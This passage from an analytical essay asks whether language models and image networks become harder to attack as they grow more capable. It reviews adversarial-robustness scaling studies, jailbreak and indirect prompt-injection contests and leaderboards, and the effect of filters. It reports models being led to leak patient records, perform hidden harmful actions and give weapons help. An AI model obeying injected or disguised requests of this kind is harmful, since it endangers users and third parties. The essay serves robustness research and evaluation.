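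If a model fails only because it lacks such help, its failure resembles that of a competent system in poor conditions. But strings of meaningless characters can also make a model comply with a harmful request, whereas no fraudster could get a cashier to hand over money by shouting gibberish. The comparison with con artistry does not apply to these attacks because they supply no false context.

Some frauds, in turn, may have no equivalent among attacks on models. Investment scams, which depend on the hope of getting rich, accounted for $7.9 billion of the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, about half the total. The employee at Mount Washington stayed in the office partly because the caller had threatened her with arrest. A model has no savings and can't go to prison. It may still behave as if it had something to lose, since scarcity raised compliance in the persuasion experiments even though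 running out of time had no consequences for the models. They may have learned to respond as people do under pressure.

### People and models in the same job

OpenAI's customer-service comparison suggests a direct test. Researchers could ask people and models to handle refund requests under the same written rules, with the same order records and the same number of messages from each customer. Some customers would be honest, and others would tell the same false stories to both groups.

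The honest customers are essential, because anyone can avoid fraud by refusing every request. Let h be the share of honest claims that a worker grants, and f the share of false ones. A standard measure of how well the worker tells them apart is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, as in the calculation of the nearest image error. Suppose a model grants 90% of honest claims and 30% of false ones, while a person grants 50% and 10%. The model loses three times as many of its encounters with liars. But its d′ is 1.81 and the person's is 1.28, so the model is better at telling liars from honest customers and is simply more generous to both. An experiment that counted only successful frauds would wrongly suggest that the person had the better grasp of the job.

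The researchers could then have both groups work alone from text in one version, and let both consult a supervisor and look up the customer's earlier claims in another. If models did much worse than people in the first version but about as well in the second, most of their gullibility would come from how companies deploy them. If the same changes to a story made it more convincing to both groups, that would support the view that models and people fall for fraud for similar reasons.

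Critics would have a stronger case if models, given the same help as people, still granted refunds that no person would. The strongest evidence would be models accepting stories that make no sense as reasons for a refund, because a worker who accepts such a story has lost track of what refunds are for as well as believed a lie.

The experiment should also continue after a fraud succeeds. The researchers could explain the trick to the people and models that fell for it, check that they can describe it correctly, and then try a variation. A model that described the trick correctly but fell for the variation would have the same gap between explaining and applying a concept that Mancoridis and colleagues measured with poems and rhyme schemes. People might not do much better, since about a quarter of the staff at UC San Diego Health clicked on at least two of the phishing emails.

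## Whether robustness grows with capability

The hospital's staff had much the same abilities in the eighth month of phishing emails as in the first, but language models gain abilities with nearly every release. Researchers can therefore check whether newer models are also harder to fool. If a new model scores better than the last because it understands more, we might expect it to be harder to mislead, just as a student who understands arithmetic should do well on any instructor's test.

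If models' scores rise but their robustness doesn't, a sceptic can argue that the higher scores probably came from something other than understanding. But expecting robustness to rise with scores assumes both that better scores reflect better understanding and that understanding protects against attack. If robustness doesn't rise, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Robustness might measure understanding, or it might have little to do with it. It might also be that even a capable system becomes robust only when its developers train for it.

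### Ten thousand small photographs

Researchers have tracked robustness longest in image classifiers. In the usual test, an attacker can change each pixel value in the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs by up to 8 brightness steps. The best networks label almost all the unaltered photographs correctly, but in early 2024 the best score under attack was only about 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger networks and more training images would close the gap.

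They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. For artificial photographs of perfect quality, one version of the law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other constants from their results. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. E stays the same, so it is the loss that would remain at any scale.

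Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to plan a larger training run. The resulting network classified 93.68% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. According to the law, matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Even with unlimited computing, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%.

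Human accuracy also seems to level off at around 90%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had misclassified, and labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming people would get all the other photographs right, their overall score would be 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 of these 2,629 photographs as "invalid" because the attack had hidden the original object or drawn a different one. In 39% of the invalid photographs, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, much as they did with the "wormhole" pictures.

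Leaving out the invalid photographs raises the network's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The researchers counted a photograph as valid partly because viewers had labelled it correctly, which somewhat inflates the human score. A larger problem is that AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network. The 90% figure is roughly the share of these pictures that people could still recognise, and the estimate of 10^30 operations is based on comparing a network under direct attack with people who were not the attack's target.

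The record has not changed since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, still ranks the 73.71% network first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists that 2024 network as the leader. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Researchers may simply have lost interest in this test, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in this part of the leaderboard, none dated later than 2024.

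These results show that robustness improves slowly with scale when developers train a network to resist attack. They are weaker evidence about general capability, because all the networks could only classify small photographs.

### Hard questions and harmful requests

For language models, the answer depends on what researchers count as an attack. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests into a single measure of capability. They checked how closely this measure matched the models' rankings on robustness tests. They did the same for image networks, using ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the more capable models were always more robust, and a negative correlation means that they tended to be less robust.

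| Test | What the system faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to defeat older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with altered wording | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Questions with stronger alterations | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in disguises that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Automated jailbreaks | Harmful requests in disguises that a model wrote | −0.43 |
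| Meaningless strings | Harmful requests with strings found by computer search | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that networks find hard | 0.98 |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Photographs altered to fool the particular network | −0.42 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that fixed sets of difficult examples mostly measure capability, while jailbreaks and gradient attacks measure something else. Scores on the ordinary questions from which AdvGLUE was made had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as scores on the altered questions. Altering the wording evidently did little to make the test measure robustness rather than ability.

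The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks explains the image results well, but not the jailbreak results, because the researchers had also prepared the jailbreaks in advance, on other models, and used them unchanged. A more likely explanation is that jailbreaks test whether a model refuses, not whether it can answer, and a more capable model can reveal more when it fails to refuse. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

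### Larger models without special training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam. The largest model had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The team attacked the models by adding short strings of computer-chosen text to the examples. They attacked only examples a model had classified correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

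Without adversarial training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. In judging whether a film review was positive, the smallest model in the Pythia family was fooled by the attack almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. Size made no difference in judging which of two words was longer. Before the attack, the larger models were more accurate than the smallest on both tasks, so similar gains in ability made them more robust on only one. In spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size.

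Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example required more computation.

Larger models also generalised better from this training, though within limits. Howe and colleagues had trained the models against strings at the end of a text, then tested them with strings placed elsewhere. When a string came nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's reading program had failed in a similar way when they moved their misleading sentence.

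The researchers also compared how much compute attack and defence require. If a developer doubled the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by using less than twice as much compute. This was true for every model size they studied, so attackers would gain ground if both sides kept doubling. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, since the models had at most about 12 billion parameters and the trend was clearest in spam detection.

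A model can take more computing to attack without being harder to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. With a gradient attack, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters required 20 times as much as one with half a billion. But the attacker has to run the model at every step, and the larger one has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of the extra computing is due to the model's size. Ready-made jailbreak templates need far less computing. Within ten tries, they worked on 99% of the requests with the small model and 94% with the large one.

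### Robustness that later training removes

Ehghaghi and colleagues also followed a single 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its training. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each kind of attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Stage of training | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After learning from example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
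| After learning which answers people prefer | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After rewards for answers that software can check | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after it had learned from example answers. The later stages of training, which developers add to make a model more useful, undid much of that protection. It seems more natural to explain this by saying that the later training rewarded something other than refusing than by saying that the model understood less at the end than it had two stages earlier.

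Safety training can also have mixed effects. Rewriting the request jailbroke the small model Qwen3-4B 98% of the time, but only 75% of the time for a version with extra safety training. The gradient attack's success rate, however, rose from 36% to 67%. Someone who tested the model with only one of these attacks would have misjudged its overall robustness.

### Two public competitions

Laboratory attacks are easy to repeat, but people who compete for money find weaknesses that researchers miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from March to April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while working as agents, for example by revealing one patient's medical records to another. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed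 repeatedly. When the organisers later tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, most of the models broke their rules in nearly all 44 scenarios within ten tries.

More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different failure rates. Extra reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and hardly helped o3-mini at all.

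In a later contest on indirect prompt injection, held on the same platform, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than attackers would achieve with a single message in practice, since participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack.

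Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks worked slightly less often on the more capable models, but this was not statistically significant. With 13 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant, so the contest is too small to rule out a moderate link. Models of similar ability can still differ considerably in how often attacks succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

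Among Anthropic's models, robustness followed capability more closely. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its capability.

They also took the attacks that succeeded against each model and tried them on all the others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. We would not expect such a lopsided pattern if each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, so robustness to prompt injection seems to be at least partly a general property that some models have more of than others, even though science scores predict it poorly.

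Jailbreak tests at the UK AI Security Institute had similar results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A better grasp of biology probably doesn't explain this difference. Davies attributes safety gains to investment in engineering, and preventing biological misuse is one of the areas where companies have invested most.

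### Success rates in 2026

By July 2026, some models were much better protected than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. They generated 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known jailbreak techniques and had experts assemble another 500. They called an attack "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

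| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two models resisted attacks that Timm and colleagues had fixed in advance, but the researchers didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are often stronger. Robustness also doesn't necessarily improve with each release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that automated attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1, although Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1.

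In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November, success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who can try hundreds of times could succeed.

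Comparing these numbers with those from the earlier contests does not show a trend, because the tasks, the attackers and the definition of success all changed.

### What a filter adds

If the library added a program that blocked any reply containing the murderer's name, the assistant would give away far fewer endings but would understand its rule no better.

Companies protect their chatbots both by training the model and by adding safeguards around it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The FAR.AI tests measured all of these together, so the large gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 is good evidence about which product is safer, but much weaker evidence about which model better understands harmful requests.

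The same product can have very different attack success rates depending on which of the two kinds of protection is measured. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent at a rate of 31% before its safeguards engaged. The rate without safeguards is more relevant to what the model understands, but a user deciding whether to trust the agent needs the rate with all safeguards running.

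A defence can work without any understanding. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried a filter that blocked any message matching one of nine text patterns. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, it cut successful jailbreaks from 10 out of 20 to 7. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them cut the number from 10 to 2.

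The standing instruction is more relevant to the question of understanding. A sentence of instructions teaches the model nothing about what is harmful, so if it works, the model could probably already recognise many of the disguised requests but was not acting on that. This would fit the view that jailbreaks reveal weak rule-keeping. But the test used only twenty prompts, the software that judged the answers had known faults, and the researchers did not check whether the instruction also made the model refuse harmless requests.

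Some filters are themselves language models, and may be good at recognising dangerous content. One could then say that the whole system understands more than the chatbot alone. On that view, the system would lose the extra understanding when someone switches the filter off. This can happen with open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. Davies reports that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and missing filters may account for some of the difference.

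### Three explanations compared

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that robustness measures understanding, because such a measure should change when understanding changes and otherwise stay much the same. Tulu 3 became easier to jailbreak as its developers made it more useful. Experts found ten universal attacks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas, and random search found more universal attacks on it overall. A change in one subject looks more like targeted work by the developer than a better grasp of why some requests are dangerous. Reznik and colleagues found that image networks that resisted attack better did not agree with people more often about what a picture showed.

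A sceptic could reply that the weak link between robustness and capability is what we should expect if higher capability scores do not come from understanding. This reply treats robustness as a better guide to understanding than capability. But robustness depends on filters, standing instructions and the order of training, so a low robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer did. Failures that remain after such measures are better evidence for the sceptic. For example, some large models learned to ignore a meaningless string near the end of a text but not at the beginning.

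If robustness were completely separate from capability, that would explain why science scores predict it so poorly and why model size made no difference to attacks on the word-length comparison task. But it would not explain why larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, or why they coped better when the attack moved. Something about being more capable made the training more effective.

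Most of the results fit the remaining possibility, that robustness comes only when developers train for it, although larger models were harder to fool about film reviews without any special training. Training for robustness is also not enough by itself. Even with it, the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked photographs, and KataGo kept losing to new rings after its developers had trained it on old ones. The best-supported conclusion is that capability helps a system learn robustness, but what it learns often covers little more than the attacks it trained on.

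Most comparisons between companies' models cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in training and filters. A better experiment would give models of several sizes the same safety training, remove the filters and attack each with equal effort, including some kinds of attack left out of the training. If the more capable models resisted these unfamiliar attacks much better, the link between robustness and understanding would look stronger than it does now. Anthropic's three models in the 2026 contest come closest to this design. Their robustness rose with capability, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the company may not have trained them all the same way.
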